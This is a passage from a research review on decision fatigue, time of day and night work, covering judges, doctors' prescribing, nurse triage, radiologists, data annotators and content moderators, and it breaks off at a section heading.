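Studies elsewhere have not found the same pattern. Shroff and Vamvourellis (2022) found equal rates of pretrial release before and after meals, which is evidence against a general recovery after eating or resting, at least in that kind of hearing. Meier and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Plonsky and colleagues in which asylum applicants heard earlier in the day were less likely to succeed, the reverse of the Israeli result. Those judges decided no more than five cases a day, which may not have been enough to tire them. Still, the result shows that a case's position can affect its outcome for reasons other than fatigue.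 One possibility is contrast, in which a judge compares each case with the one before.

The original study therefore supports a narrower conclusion than people usually draw from it. In the Israeli hearings, requests heard later in a session were less likely to succeed, and neither lawyers nor the timing of breaks seems to explain all the difference. Fatigue may be the cause, but nobody has shown that it is, and the fall from 65% to almost zero is a poor estimate of how much fatigue affects judges.

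Researchers still cite the study without these qualifications. In *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians*, Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues (2026) present it as a notable demonstration of decision fatigue, including the recovery after lunch, and do not mention the objections. *Judicial breakfast as an external factor in judicial decision making in courts* names a theory of judging after the study's three authors. In *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, Chatziathanasiou (2022) objects that writers on law cite hungry judges to answer worries about using AI in court, even though the finding is in doubt.

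## Doctors' prescribing and screening decisions through the day

The Israeli parole study made Jeffrey Linder, a doctor and researcher in Boston, wonder whether time of day also affects doctors' decisions, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Doctors more likely to prescribe antibiotics later in the day* (2014). Primary care suits the question because doctors make similar decisions about one patient after another, and electronic records preserve millions of those decisions. Most researchers have simply compared patients seen early with patients seen late, so many of the doubts about the parole study apply here too. A Swedish team found a better setting, where chance largely determines whether a patient reaches a fresh nurse or one near the end of a shift.

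### Antibiotics, cancer screening and opioids

Linder and colleagues (2014) examined 21,867 visits to 204 clinicians for acute respiratory infections, such as bronchitis and sinusitis. Doctors often prescribe unnecessary antibiotics for these infections. Patients received a prescription at 44% of visits, and the rate rose during both the morning and the afternoon session, both for infections that sometimes need antibiotics and for those that never do. The increase came late in the session, since the adjusted odds of a prescription were almost the same in the second hour as in the first (odds ratio 1.01). The hospital's press release, published by Medical Xpress as *If you want an antibiotic see your doctor later in the day* (2014), reports that about 5 percent more patients received antibiotics by the end of a session.

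Hsiang, Mehta and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Primary Care Clinic Appointment Time With Clinician Ordering*, studied cancer screening, where ordering a test takes more effort than not ordering one. Their sample was patients due for screening at 33 American practices, 19,254 for breast cancer and 33,468 for colorectal cancer. They recorded whether the clinician ordered a test at the visit and whether the patient completed one within a year.

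| Appointment | Breast: ordered | Breast: completed | Colorectal: ordered | Colorectal: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 a.m. | 63.7% | 33.2% | 36.5% | 28.0% |
| 11 a.m. | 48.7% | 23.8% | 31.3% | 23.6% |
| Noon | 56.2% | 26.3% | 34.4% | 25.6% |
| 5 p.m. | 47.8% | 17.8% | 23.4% | 17.8% |

Hsiang and colleagues then compared each clinician's earlier and later patients, adjusting for age, income, insurance and other illnesses. The odds of ordering each kind of test fell by about 6% an hour and were little more than half as high at 5 p.m. as at 8 a.m. The recovery at noon, which looks like the effect of a lunch break, is less clear after adjustment. For colorectal tests, the adjusted odds were lower at noon than at 11 a.m. and rose only at 1 p.m.

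Comparing order rates with completion rates helps to separate what clinicians decided from what patients did afterwards. For every 100 breast screening orders, 52 screenings were completed at 8 a.m. and 37 at 5 p.m. If that ratio had stayed at 52, the drop in orders would have lowered completion from 33% to about 25%. Completion fell to 18%, so nearly half of the decline arose after the visit. For colorectal screening, the ratio barely changed (77 and 76), so fewer orders can explain almost all of the decline. These ratios are rough because some patients may have completed a test ordered at another visit. Orders also depend partly on patients, who can decline a test before the clinician orders it.

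In *Association of Primary Care Clinic Appointment Time With Opioid Prescribing*, Neprash and Barnett (2019) studied 678,319 appointments with 5,603 American doctors, all for patients with a new painful condition and no opioid prescription in the past year. After adjustment, doctors prescribed an opioid at 4.0% of their first three appointments of the day and 5.3% of the 19th to 21st. If the rate had stayed at its early level, they would have written 4,459 fewer opioid prescriptions, or about 14% of the total. Doctors prescribed anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen at close to 14% of appointments throughout the day, so they were not prescribing more of every painkiller. The records contain only the doctors' orders, and some patients may never have collected the drug.

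### Opposite predictions for different drugs

Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions*, tried to make the theory of decision fatigue easier to refute by predicting that prescribing would rise for some drugs and fall for others as the day went on. They expected general practitioners (GPs) to prescribe more antibiotics, opioids and benzodiazepines (drugs for anxiety and insomnia). Patients often ask for these, and refusing takes an explanation. They expected GPs to prescribe fewer statins, which lower cholesterol, and fewer osteoporosis drugs. To prescribe a preventive drug, a GP may have to remember it during a visit about something else, look up old test results and persuade a patient who feels well.

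The test used 262,456 consultations by 2,909 Australian GPs between 2013 and 2016. The odds ratios below compare consultations 15 places apart in a GP's day, which is about the length of an average working day.

| Drug | Prediction | Odds ratio over 15 consultations (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | Rise | 1.09 (1.06 to 1.12) |
| Opioids | Rise | No significant change |
| Benzodiazepines | Rise | 0.94 (0.89 to 0.98) |
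| Statins | Fall | 0.79 (0.75 to 0.83) |
| Osteoporosis drugs | Fall | 0.75 (0.69 to 0.81) |

Three of the five predictions held, and Maier and colleagues found the same three changes in another 234,219 consultations from 2000 to 2003. The fall in benzodiazepine prescribing appeared only in the newer data, where it came mainly from the 41st and later consultations of very long days.

The unadjusted rates show larger changes. GPs prescribed antibiotics at 10% of first consultations and 16.6% of fortieth ones, but only the busiest GPs see 40 patients in a day, so the two figures describe different groups of doctors. Applying the adjusted estimate to a starting rate of 10% gives about 12% at the fortieth consultation, a rise roughly a third as large as the unadjusted one. More of the fall in statin prescribing remains after adjustment. The unadjusted rate dropped from 4.7% to 1.9%, and the adjusted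 estimate implies a drop to about 2.6%.

Opioid prescribing did not rise, and Maier and colleagues suggest this is because Australia regulates these drugs strictly, so prescribing one may not be the default there. They may be right, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result.

### Swedish nurses and the next caller

In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) studied nurses on Sweden's medical advice line, 1177. The nurses talk to each caller, typically for six or seven minutes, and rate how soon the caller needs to see someone, from 0 ("wait") to 4 ("immediately"). The system assigns calls in a nearly random order, so nurses can't save easy calls for the end of a shift.

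The study was a Registered Report, meaning the journal reviewed and accepted the plan before the researchers had the new data. They had already explored 203,100 records from 2019 and 2020 to find fair comparisons. They specified in the plan which new calls to include, what to measure, how to analyse it and what would count as support. They then obtained records of 231,076 calls from late 2021 and late 2022, handled by 174 nurses.

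They predicted that tired nurses would give higher ratings, since sending a caller to a doctor is safe and avoids further questions. They also expected tired nurses to choose their personal default more often, which is the rating each nurse gave most often to that type of complaint.

They tested both predictions in two ways. The first compared morning and afternoon nurses between one and five in the afternoon, when their shifts overlap and both groups draw callers from the same queue. The morning nurses had worked 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked 0.6 hours and taken about four. The second compared calls just before and just after a break of 8 to 40 minutes, in stretches where a nurse took at least five calls both before and after the break, with little pause between calls.

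| Comparison | Odds of choosing the default | Difference in urgency (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| End of morning shift vs start of afternoon shift | 1.07 times (0.94 to 1.20) | 0.05 (−0.002 to 0.10) |
| Before vs after a break | 0.91 times (0.77 to 1.06) | −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) |

Decision fatigue should produce odds above 1 and differences above 0. Around breaks, the estimates were below 1 and below 0, so the study did not reproduce the earlier finding that nurses became more cautious the longer they went without a break.

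Andersson and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. In all four tests, the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted one. These ratios depend heavily on the range of effect sizes assumed in the analysis. For differences in urgency, the researchers used a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, although the scale runs only from 0 to 4. This put about 69% of the probability on impossible differences, so a small real difference would fit the no-effect hypothesis better. Narrowing the curve to match the effect the study was designed to detect makes the comparison of urgency between shifts roughly neutral. The comparisons around breaks still favour no effect by about 10 to 1 or more.

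The intervals in the table are a better guide because they depend much less on this choice. The researchers designed the study to detect a difference of 0.20 standard deviations, or odds of 1.5, which is half the effect that an earlier study reported for surgeons. All four intervals exclude effects that large, but a difference of a few hundredths of a standard deviation remains possible.

Nurses use software that suggests questions for each symptom, which may keep their ratings steady even when they are tired. The researchers also inferred breaks from gaps between calls, but nurses might have spent some of those gaps on paperwork, which could also have hidden the effects of fatigue.

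### Which patients come late

Andersson and colleagues also found that nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of callers around 8 a.m., 19.3% around 6 p.m. and 21.1% around midnight. The rise is more likely to come from different people calling in the evening, when other clinics are closed, than from decision fatigue, since the fair comparisons found almost no sign of fatigue. Many studies would have treated the same pattern as evidence of decision fatigue.

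The mix of patients can explain much of the difference in prescribing between times of day. *Diagnosis-linked antibiotic prescribing in Swedish primary care* reports that patients received antibiotics for 42% of respiratory infections during office hours and 55% outside them. Within most diagnoses, however, the rates were nearly the same. Doctors prescribed antibiotics for about 10% of ordinary upper respiratory infections at any hour, and for more than 80% of sore throats and ear infections. Sore throats and ear infections made up about 24% of cases in office hours and 42% outside them. If doctors had kept to their office-hours rate for each diagnosis, out-of-hours patients would still have received antibiotics in about 52% of cases. The mix of diagnoses therefore explains around 10 of the 13 percentage points. It could explain slightly less if doctors sometimes choose a diagnosis to justify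 a prescription they have already decided on.

This is a serious problem for the Australian study, because Maier and colleagues counted prescriptions per consultation of any kind and did not adjust for the reason for the visit. They also had no record of which patients had booked ahead. If people with new infections tend to fill the later slots, antibiotic prescribing will rise through the day and preventive prescribing will fall, as decision fatigue predicts, even if no GP tires. The opioid result fits neither explanation especially well.

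Linder's team reduced the differences between patients seen earlier and later in the day by studying only respiratory infections. Neprash and Barnett did so by studying only appointments for new pain that were booked at least two days ahead. Still, 30% of patients in the first six appointments in the opioid study had no chronic illness, compared with 37% from the 13th onwards. The rise in opioid prescribing persisted when Neprash and Barnett looked only at patients with the same type of insurance and the same appointment length.

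### Running late

Neprash and Barnett used the actual start time of each appointment to measure lateness. Among appointments in the same hour of the day, doctors prescribed opioids at 4.4% of those that started less than ten minutes late and 5.2% of those that started an hour or more late. Time of day cannot explain this difference. The number of earlier decisions is unlikely to explain it either, because a doctor who is behind schedule has usually seen fewer patients by that hour. Time pressure is a better explanation, although a doctor may also be late because the day's patients were unusually difficult.

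*The association between primary care appointment lengths and opioid prescribing* found that patients with new pain who had never taken opioids were less likely to be prescribed them in a 15-minute appointment than in a longer one. This suggests that less time does not always lead to more opioid prescribing. However, clinics may book longer appointments for patients with worse pain, and a doctor with a short appointment is not necessarily running late.

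Chance changes to the schedule provide a cleaner test because they don't depend on how tired the doctor is. *The Effects of Time Pressure on Primary Care Physician Decision Making* describes a design based on patients who miss their appointments, cancel that morning or book at the last minute. In the records of a large American provider, doctors under more time pressure from these changes recorded fewer diagnoses per visit. They probably dealt with fewer of the patient's problems, which could also reduce screening orders late in a session without any decision fatigue.

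In *Decision fatigue in hospital medicine*, Kruer, Boyd and colleagues (2025) followed 43 hospital doctors over 1,306 working days, usually in blocks of seven. They looked for events such as giving a patient two drugs with opposite effects or ordering a possibly needless blood transfusion. At least one event occurred on 23% of days. Each further day in a block multiplied the odds of an event by 1.02 (0.96 to 1.09). This gives no sign that events became more likely as a block went on, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate increase. It did not test for changes within a day.

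Each additional patient raised the odds of an event by 11%. Kruer and colleagues interpret this as a sign that workload may threaten the quality of care, but it is weak evidence that busy doctors decide less well. Even if the risk per patient were constant, one more patient on a typical day of 13 would raise the odds by about 9%. The same problem applies to the radiologists' busy shifts.

### What patients want at five o'clock

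Patients also get tired, and those who book late appointments may differ from those who come early. Hsiang and colleagues note that patients may decline to discuss screening at the end of the day because they want to go home. The records would show only a missing order, which could look like the clinician's omission. The extra drop in completed breast screening among late patients is consistent with patients contributing to the decline, since clinicians had already ordered those tests. These patients may have jobs or family duties that make it hard to attend another appointment.

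For antibiotics, patients may have the opposite effect. Linder conceded that some might time their visits to get a prescription, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal. To distinguish this from a change in the doctor, researchers would need to know what patients asked for, which billing and prescription records do not include.

### Choosing the outcome afterwards

Andersson and colleagues think the main weakness of this literature is that researchers have too many ways to find an effect. They can measure fatigue by the hour, the position in the queue or the time since a break, and they can choose among many outcomes. If they test five unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 23% chance that at least one will look significant even if fatigue has no effect.

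An early version of Linder's study shows how many reasonable ways there are to select and analyze the data. Patient Care Online's *Antibiotic Prescriptions for ARIs More Likely at Day's End* reports on a 2013 conference poster covering 31,838 visits to 561 clinicians. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics at 55.2% of first visits in a session and 58.7% of later ones, and at 60.3% of visits in the last hour and 57.6% of the rest. The paper published a year later covered about 10,000 fewer visits and less than half as many clinicians, and it compared each hour with the first. Prescribing rose in both versions, so the conclusion does not seem to depend on these choices, but the size of the effect might.

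The military study by Gutman and colleagues shows most clearly why outcomes need to be specified in advance. It covers two million visits to 317 doctors in Israeli army clinics. The researchers chose antibiotic prescribing for respiratory infections and X-rays for back pain as outcomes because earlier research had linked similar decisions to fatigue. Neither showed a consistent trend over the day. Antibiotic prescribing fell from 9.7% at 8 a.m. to 8.8% at 4 p.m.

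Other decisions did change. Between eight o'clock and four, the share of visits at which doctors gave sick leave fell from 12.4% to 8.0%, and the share at which they exempted soldiers from particular duties fell from 7.8% to 5.6%. Referrals to an emergency department rose from 2.3% to 3.0% by noon, fell to 2.4% at one o'clock and reached 3.0% again at four. Gutman and colleagues interpret these changes as a sign that tired doctors choose options that save effort and suit the army.

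Yet granting sick leave can be the easy option. In the focus groups for *Physicians’ experiences of assessing and supporting fatigued patients in primary care*, doctors described giving sick leave they might otherwise have avoided because they had no time to discuss anything else. If sick leave had risen through the day in the army clinics, that too could have counted as decision fatigue. Gutman and colleagues did not adjust for how ill the soldiers were or how busy the clinic was, and soldiers who wake up too ill for duty presumably come in the morning. In their discussion, they warn about exemptions rising late in the day, although exemptions fell in their own data.

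### A changed rate is not a loss of accuracy

Even if tiredness did change how often doctors prescribe, their decisions would not necessarily be worse. Suppose a doctor prescribes antibiotics to 40 of 100 patients with coughs in the morning and to 45 of another 100 in the afternoon. Three changes could each produce this increase.

| | Patients who need antibiotics | Treated correctly | Treated needlessly | Wrongly left untreated | Total errors | d′ |
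|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 20 | 16 | 24 | 4 | 28 | 1.37 |
| Afternoon: more patients need treatment | 30 | 24 | 21 | 6 | 27 | 1.37 |
| Afternoon: doctor prescribes more readily | 20 | 17 | 28 | 3 | 31 | 1.42 |
| Afternoon: doctor judges less well | 20 | 14 | 31 | 6 | 37 | 0.81 |

The prescribing rate is 45% in all three afternoons, but the errors range from 27 to 37. Researchers cannot tell the afternoons apart unless they know which patients needed the drug. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that they could not judge whether any particular prescription was appropriate.

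The right prescribing decision may depend on the time of day. *Prescribing antibiotics to 'at-risk' children with influenza-like illness in primary care* describes how GPs responded to a hypothetical child who falls ill on a Friday evening. One said that on a Friday morning she could see the child again a few hours later, but that the evening decision was harder because she might not be working the next day. A prescription that would be unnecessary in the morning can be a sensible precaution when nobody will check on the child. Another GP admitted that the threshold for prescribing was lower on Friday evenings partly because a prescription gets the patient out of the room sooner. Both reasons would contribute to the same rise in evening prescribing in the records.

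In a few cases, guidelines help show whether a decision was correct. Antibiotics are never the right treatment for some of the infections in Linder's data, so every prescription for them is an error, provided the doctor recorded the correct diagnosis. In the 2013 version, doctors prescribed antibiotics for such infections at 45.1% of visits at the start of a session and 48.8% of later ones. This increase is better evidence of worse decisions than a rise in prescribing overall. But the 3.7-point difference is small compared with the 45% of these patients who received an unnecessary antibiotic at the start of a session.

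## Time of day, night work and lost sleep

Alertness depends on two processes that continue whether or not a person is working. Sleep pressure is the need for sleep, which builds up while people are awake and falls while they sleep. The body clock is an internal rhythm of about 24 hours that makes it easier to stay awake at some times than at others. Either can make judgment worse late in a shift, which can be mistaken for an effect of time on task.

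### Sleep pressure and the body clock

*Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model* (Dijk, 2026) reviews 40 years of experiments on how these processes combine. In the original model, sleep pressure rises towards a ceiling during waking, covering 63% of the distance in about 18 hours. During sleep, it falls by 63% in about four hours. At these rates, eight hours of sleep remove about 85% of the pressure and a 90-minute nap removes about 30%.

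In people who sleep at night, the body clock promotes wakefulness most strongly at about 10 p.m. and sleep most strongly at about 5 or 6 a.m. This helps them stay alert in the evening, even though they have been awake since morning.

Sleep pressure and the body clock normally change together over the day. To separate them, researchers have volunteers live on "days" so long or short that the body clock can't adjust to them. In one experiment, volunteers repeatedly stayed awake for 28.6 hours and then had 14.3 hours for sleep. At about 10 p.m. by their body clocks, even 25 hours awake only slightly affected their performance on a test of matching symbols to digits. At 6 a.m., they performed fairly well after 5 to 10 hours awake but very badly after 20 to 25. Long hours awake therefore do the most harm when the body clock is at its lowest point.

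A ten-minute break interrupts time on task but hardly changes sleep pressure or the body clock. A nap lowers sleep pressure without resetting the body clock. Dijk reports that a nap before a simulated night shift improved performance.

On a day shift, the body clock increasingly promotes wakefulness as the hours pass, which partly offsets the effects of time on task and sleep pressure. On a shift from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., this drive for wakefulness starts near its peak and ends at its lowest point, so all three factors would make performance fall.

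### Which tasks suffer most from lost sleep

Researchers often measure the effect of sleep loss with the psychomotor vigilance task. For five to ten minutes, a person watches for a light that appears at random intervals of a few seconds and presses a button as soon as they see it. The main measure is the number of lapses, meaning missed or very slow responses. The light is easy to see and always requires the same response, so a difficult judgment can't explain a lapse.

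*A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables* (Lim and Dinges, 2010) combined results from 70 articles on healthy adults who had gone without sleep, typically for 24 to 48 hours. The table shows some of the average effects in standard deviations, where negative numbers mean worse performance.

| Type of test | Measure | Effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
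| Simple attention, such as the psychomotor vigilance task | Lapses | −0.76 (−0.95 to −0.58) |
| Working memory | Accuracy | −0.56 (−0.74 to −0.37) |
| Complex attention, such as the Stroop task | Accuracy | −0.48 (−0.64 to −0.32) |
| Reasoning | Accuracy | −0.13 (−0.27 to 0.02) |

If individual changes follow a bell curve, about 78% of people would lapse more after losing sleep, but only about 55% would reason less accurately. If sleep loss had no effect, both figures would be 50%.

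The small effect on reasoning comes from only 12 results, and several of the studies found large losses, so it doesn't show that tired people can still judge well. The meta-analysis gives no estimate for decisions like those of a parole judge or an annotator, because Lim and Dinges left out studies of decision-making, whose measures varied too much to combine.

One explanation for the difference between tasks is that a puzzle holds people's attention, while a monotonous task requires them to keep themselves attentive. If so, repetition matters as well as difficulty, and an annotator's work may become less like a reasoning test and more like watching for a light after hundreds of comparisons in a night.

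Self-pacing may protect performance after lost sleep, as it seems to in long reading sessions. In *Meta-analysis of the relationship between total sleep deprivation and performance*, Koslowsky and Babkoff combined 27 studies and found that sleep loss was more strongly linked to performance when the task set the pace than when people did. It was also more strongly linked to speed than to accuracy, though Lim and Dinges found no such difference between speed and accuracy within any type of test.

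Many workers sleep too little rather than not at all. *Impact of one night of sleep restriction on sleepiness and cognitive function* (2024) combined 44 studies in which people had two to six hours to sleep. Lapses rose by 0.49 standard deviations, but there was no significant effect on working memory, choice reaction time or the ability to hold back a response. *A meta analytic investigation of the effect of sleep deprivation* did find a moderate loss in the ability to hold back a response. The evidence is therefore more consistent for increased lapses than for worse performance on complex tasks.

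### Radiologists' errors at night

*Radiologists Make More Errors Interpreting Off-Hours Body CT Studies during Overnight Assignments* (Patel and colleagues, 2020) examined 10,090 scans of the abdomen or pelvis that 32 radiologists read outside normal working hours. Senior radiologists reviewed each scan within ten hours and counted a disagreement as an error if it affected the patient's care.

| When the radiologist read the scan | Scans | Scans with an error |
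|---|---|---|
| Day | 2,195 | 44 (2.0%) |
| Night, first half of the assignment | 4,537 | 115 (2.5%) |
| Night, second half of the assignment | 3,358 | 125 (3.7%) |

The error rate for the whole night was 3.0%, and 22 of the 32 radiologists had a higher rate at night than during the day. The difference between the day and the first half of the night was small enough to be due to chance, so the clearest increase came late in the night.

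A heavier workload is unlikely to explain the radiologists' extra errors at night. They read about a quarter fewer scans in the second half of the night than in the first, and Radiology Business' *Radiologists make significantly more mistakes on the night shift* reports that their work was less intense at night than during the day. They also had at least 11 hours off before each assignment, according to Patient Safety Solutions. But patients scanned at night may have been more seriously ill, and the raw error rates don't adjust for this.

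Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2023), in *Daytime, evening, and overnight*, found a similar pattern for more advanced types of scan. Major discrepancies occurred in 0.15% of those read during the day, 0.20% in the evening and 0.23% overnight.

Hanna, Zygmont and colleagues (2018) avoided the problem of different patients in *The Effects of Fatigue from Overnight Shifts on Radiology Search Patterns*. Twelve radiologists read the same 20 bone X-rays at 4 p.m., near the end of a day shift, and at 8 a.m., after a night shift. Both tests followed a long stretch of work, so hours worked are unlikely to explain much of the difference.

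| | Fractures found | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the end of a day shift | 124 of 180 (69%) | 4 of 60 (7%) | 1.99 | 0.50 |
| After a night shift | 108 of 180 (60%) | 7 of 60 (12%) | 1.45 | 0.47 |

The last two columns, calculated from the pooled counts, suggest that the radiologists became worse at telling fractures from normal bones, while their criterion hardly changed. These estimates are rough because false alarms were rare. However, a measure based on confidence ratings also fell, from 0.926 to 0.806, and 11 of the 12 radiologists did worse after the night shift. In breast screening, by contrast, the criterion became stricter over a session and d′ changed little.

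They also took longer, averaging 36 seconds per X-ray instead of 25. Eye tracking showed that they first looked at the fracture about four seconds later. When they missed a fracture, they had spent less time looking at it than when they missed one during the day. Hanna and colleagues suggest that sleepiness slows people down, whereas impatience at the end of a day speeds them up. They add that the radiologists may have taken more care because they knew researchers were watching. An employer who identifies tired workers only by whether they speed up could miss people affected by a night shift.

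### Several nights in a row

Performance could improve over a run of night shifts if the body clock adapts, or get worse if workers lose more sleep each day. Light can reset the body clock, so workers may adapt if they work under bright lights and sleep in a dark room, but may not if they travel home in daylight and return to normal hours on days off.

Sleeping during the day is difficult because the body clock is starting to promote wakefulness. Dijk reports that people who go to bed in the early morning after a night shift tend to sleep poorly after the first few hours, and that this is worse in older people. Repeated short sleep also makes long hours awake more harmful at the body clock's lowest point.

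The harm from missing hours of sleep depends on how quickly sleep removes sleep pressure. By the original estimate, about 30% of the pressure remains after five hours of sleep and 15% after eight. Dijk notes that later estimates put recovery at about twice that speed, which would leave 10% after five hours and 3% after eight. The faster estimate makes a single short sleep look less harmful, but researchers disagree about whether the brain activity used to make these estimates measures recovery.

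The radiologists in Patel and colleagues' study worked at most five assignments in a row before at least 48 hours off. The study's error rates combine first and later nights, so they can't show whether the radiologists adapted or became more tired. An employer can't assume that a worker's fifth night will be easier than the first.

### Night shifts in data work

Data workers may work at night because a client is in another time zone or a contractor operates around the clock. In *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, Arends (2026) interviewed a Kenyan woman, identified as Grace, who worked from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. in April 2026 at the Nairobi office of Sama, an outsourcing company that supplied workers to train Meta's AI systems. Meta's software recorded her productivity and bathroom breaks. That month, Sama announced it was laying off Grace and more than 1,000 colleagues after Meta ended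 its contract.

This is one worker's account, so it can't show how common night shifts are. Arends writes that contracts for data work also pass through subsidiaries in India and the Philippines, but does not report working hours there. Annotators far from the client don't necessarily have to work at night. If a company in San Francisco sends out a batch at 5 p.m. in April, someone in Manila can start on it at 8 a.m. But if the client wants annotators available from nine to five San Francisco time, those in Manila have to work from midnight to 8 a.m., and those in India from 9:30 p.m. to 5:30 a.m.

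### Time stamps in another time zone

Annotation software often records each label's submission time in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which is three hours behind Nairobi time, so Grace's shift would appear as 19:00 to 03:00.

| UTC | Nairobi | Manila | San Francisco in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19:00 | 10 p.m. | 3 a.m. | Noon |
| 23:00 | 2 a.m. | 7 a.m. | 4 p.m. |
| 02:00 | 5 a.m. | 10 a.m. | 7 p.m. |

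If Grace's body clock had not adapted to night work, it would be near its lowest point at 5 a.m. in Nairobi. A manager in San Francisco who viewed the records in local time would see the labels she made then marked 7 p.m. and might mistake any rise in errors for ordinary evening tiredness.

Combining data from workers in several countries can also hide the effect. Suppose equal numbers of annotators in Nairobi and Manila work around the clock. Both groups get 5% of labels wrong at most hours and 8% between 4 and 6 a.m. local time. Nairobi's error rate rises from 01:00 to 03:00 UTC and Manila's from 20:00 to 22:00. A combined graph in UTC would show two increases, each to only 6.5%, and neither would look like an early-morning effect.

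Recording local time solves this problem, but the start time of the shift is also needed to separate the effects of the body clock from those of time on task. Ideally, the record would also include when the person woke up and how many nights in a row they have worked.

### Label quality by hour

No published study appears to have measured label quality by annotators' body-clock time. Researchers often have time stamps but don't use them for this. In *Minority Reports*, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) analysed more than a million image labels from annotators who chose their own hours. Their model of disagreement with the majority includes the date and how long each annotator had been continuously active, but not the local hour. If long stretches of activity tended to fall at a particular time of day, the body clock could explain some of the apparent effect of continuous activity.

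*Harnessing the Web for Population-Scale Physiological Sensing* (2017) measured how quickly people typed and clicked while using a search engine. They did both most slowly at around 4 a.m., and over the day keystroke times varied by 31% and click times by 12%. This is only indirect evidence about judgment work, because slower typing does not show that people's judgments were worse.

Differences between morning and evening labels could also reflect who was working rather than how alert they were. CloudResearch's *How to control time of day bias* reports that people who took online studies in the morning were more conscientious and less anxious than those who took them in the evening.

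*The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) came closest to separating the two. It studied trained judges who rated web pages for Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, average scores ranged from 3.8 points below the overall mean to 2.7 points above it, depending on the judge's local time, and were lowest between 2 and 6 a.m. The effect remained after the researchers allowed for differences between judges, so harsher judges working at night do not fully explain it.

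The effect of a long session also depended on the time of day. The longer judges worked, the higher they scored during the day and the lower they scored at night. Averaging across all hours would hide these opposite trends.

Lower scores are not necessarily less accurate. Local time is also an unreliable guide to a judge's body-clock time, because some judges working at 4 a.m. may have adapted to night work. Thomas and colleagues suggest that mood may explain the pattern and that fatigue may also contribute.

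Even so, a 6.5-point difference is larger than the few points that usually separate two versions of the search engine. If judges rated one version at 4 a.m. and the other at 2 p.m., the second could look better only because of the hour. The same could happen if annotators scored two AI responses at different times. Comparing the responses side by side largely avoids this problem but does not prevent the lapses that lost sleep causes.

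## Repeated exposure to disturbing content

The effects of violent or abusive material may build up over months, whereas a night's sleep removes most of a day's sleepiness. Content moderators, who decide whether posts, images and videos break a platform's rules, see a lot of this material, as do some people who label data for AI systems. Whether the exposure harms them and whether it changes their judgments are separate questions. A moderator could sleep badly for years and still apply the rules correctly, or feel fine and gradually let more violence through.

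### Distress among moderators

Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 moderators at an international company that serves the entertainment industry. They used the CORE-10, which has ten questions about distress over the past week and a total score from 0 to 40. About 24% of the moderators scored in the moderate-to-severe range, and 34% scored 13 or more, a level associated with clinical depression.

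About 80% of the company's moderators answered, so the results probably don't reflect only the most distressed. An earlier anonymous online survey found higher rates, 35% and 48%, but nobody knows how many moderators saw it and chose not to reply. Its respondents had also been in the job longer, 52 months on average compared with 21.

How unusual these rates are depends on the comparison group. In other studies, 17% of students scored in the moderate-to-severe range, and adults in the general population averaged 4.7 points, compared with 10.7 for the moderators. Neither group is a close match, because most of the moderators worked in Asia and were in their twenties or early thirties.

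Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on the CORE-10 than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and had more symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering. This looks more like a jump at daily exposure than the dose–response effect Spence and DeMarco describe, because moderators who saw such content weekly or monthly scored only about 0.2 points higher than those who saw it less often or never. The survey measured how often moderators saw distressing content, but not for how many hours.

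The direction of cause is also uncertain, because the moderators reported how often they saw content they found distressing. Someone who is already anxious or depressed may find more of the same material distressing and so report more exposure. Records of what each moderator reviewed would avoid this problem.

Other parts of the job can also cause distress. GIZ (2026), Germany's development agency, describes how software that monitors data workers' keystrokes, errors and productivity in real time increases stress. Good conditions may offset some of the harm. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, half of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support thought the change had improved their wellbeing. The company gives its moderators specially designed support.

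### Following moderators over time

A single survey can't show whether moderators get worse as exposure accumulates. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 moderators at TaskUs, an outsourcing company that offered them its resilience training, and compared scores at about two, eight and 14 months in the job.

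Secondary trauma hardly changed among the 131 moderators who completed all three surveys. The average score went from 20.2 to 21.2 on a scale from 10 to 50, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Burnout rose by 1.2 points, also on a scale from 10 to 50, but its average stayed in the low range.

These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the training protected anyone, because there was no control group. The researchers all worked for TaskUs, which also screens applicants for traits that might put them at risk. The average moderator had done the job for two months by the first survey, so the study could have missed an early rise in distress.

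People who coped badly may also have dropped out. The published averages imply that the 180 moderators without a third survey started with slightly more secondary trauma than the others (21.8 compared with 20.2), and that their burnout rose more between the first two surveys (1.4 points compared with 0.8). Some of them had joined too late for a third survey, but if others left because of distress, the remaining group would look healthier than moderators in general.

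Clinical reports show that the harm to an individual can be serious. Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues (2024), in *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation*, describe a moderator with post-traumatic stress disorder. One case can't show how common the disorder is among moderators.

Recent press accounts describe workloads that the surveys barely cover. The Siasat Daily's *The Indian women who watch Internet's worst content so AI can moderate* retells a Guardian report from February 2026 about Monsumi Murmu, a 26-year-old who works from her family's veranda in Jharkhand. She views at least 800 violent or sexual images and videos a day. She could not sleep for the first few months, and later the images stopped shocking her. "In the end, you don't feel disturbed – you feel blank," she said. The Guardian contacted eight Indian data-annotation and moderation companies. Two said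 they offered psychological support, and the others said the work was not demanding enough to require it.

### How exposure could change judgments

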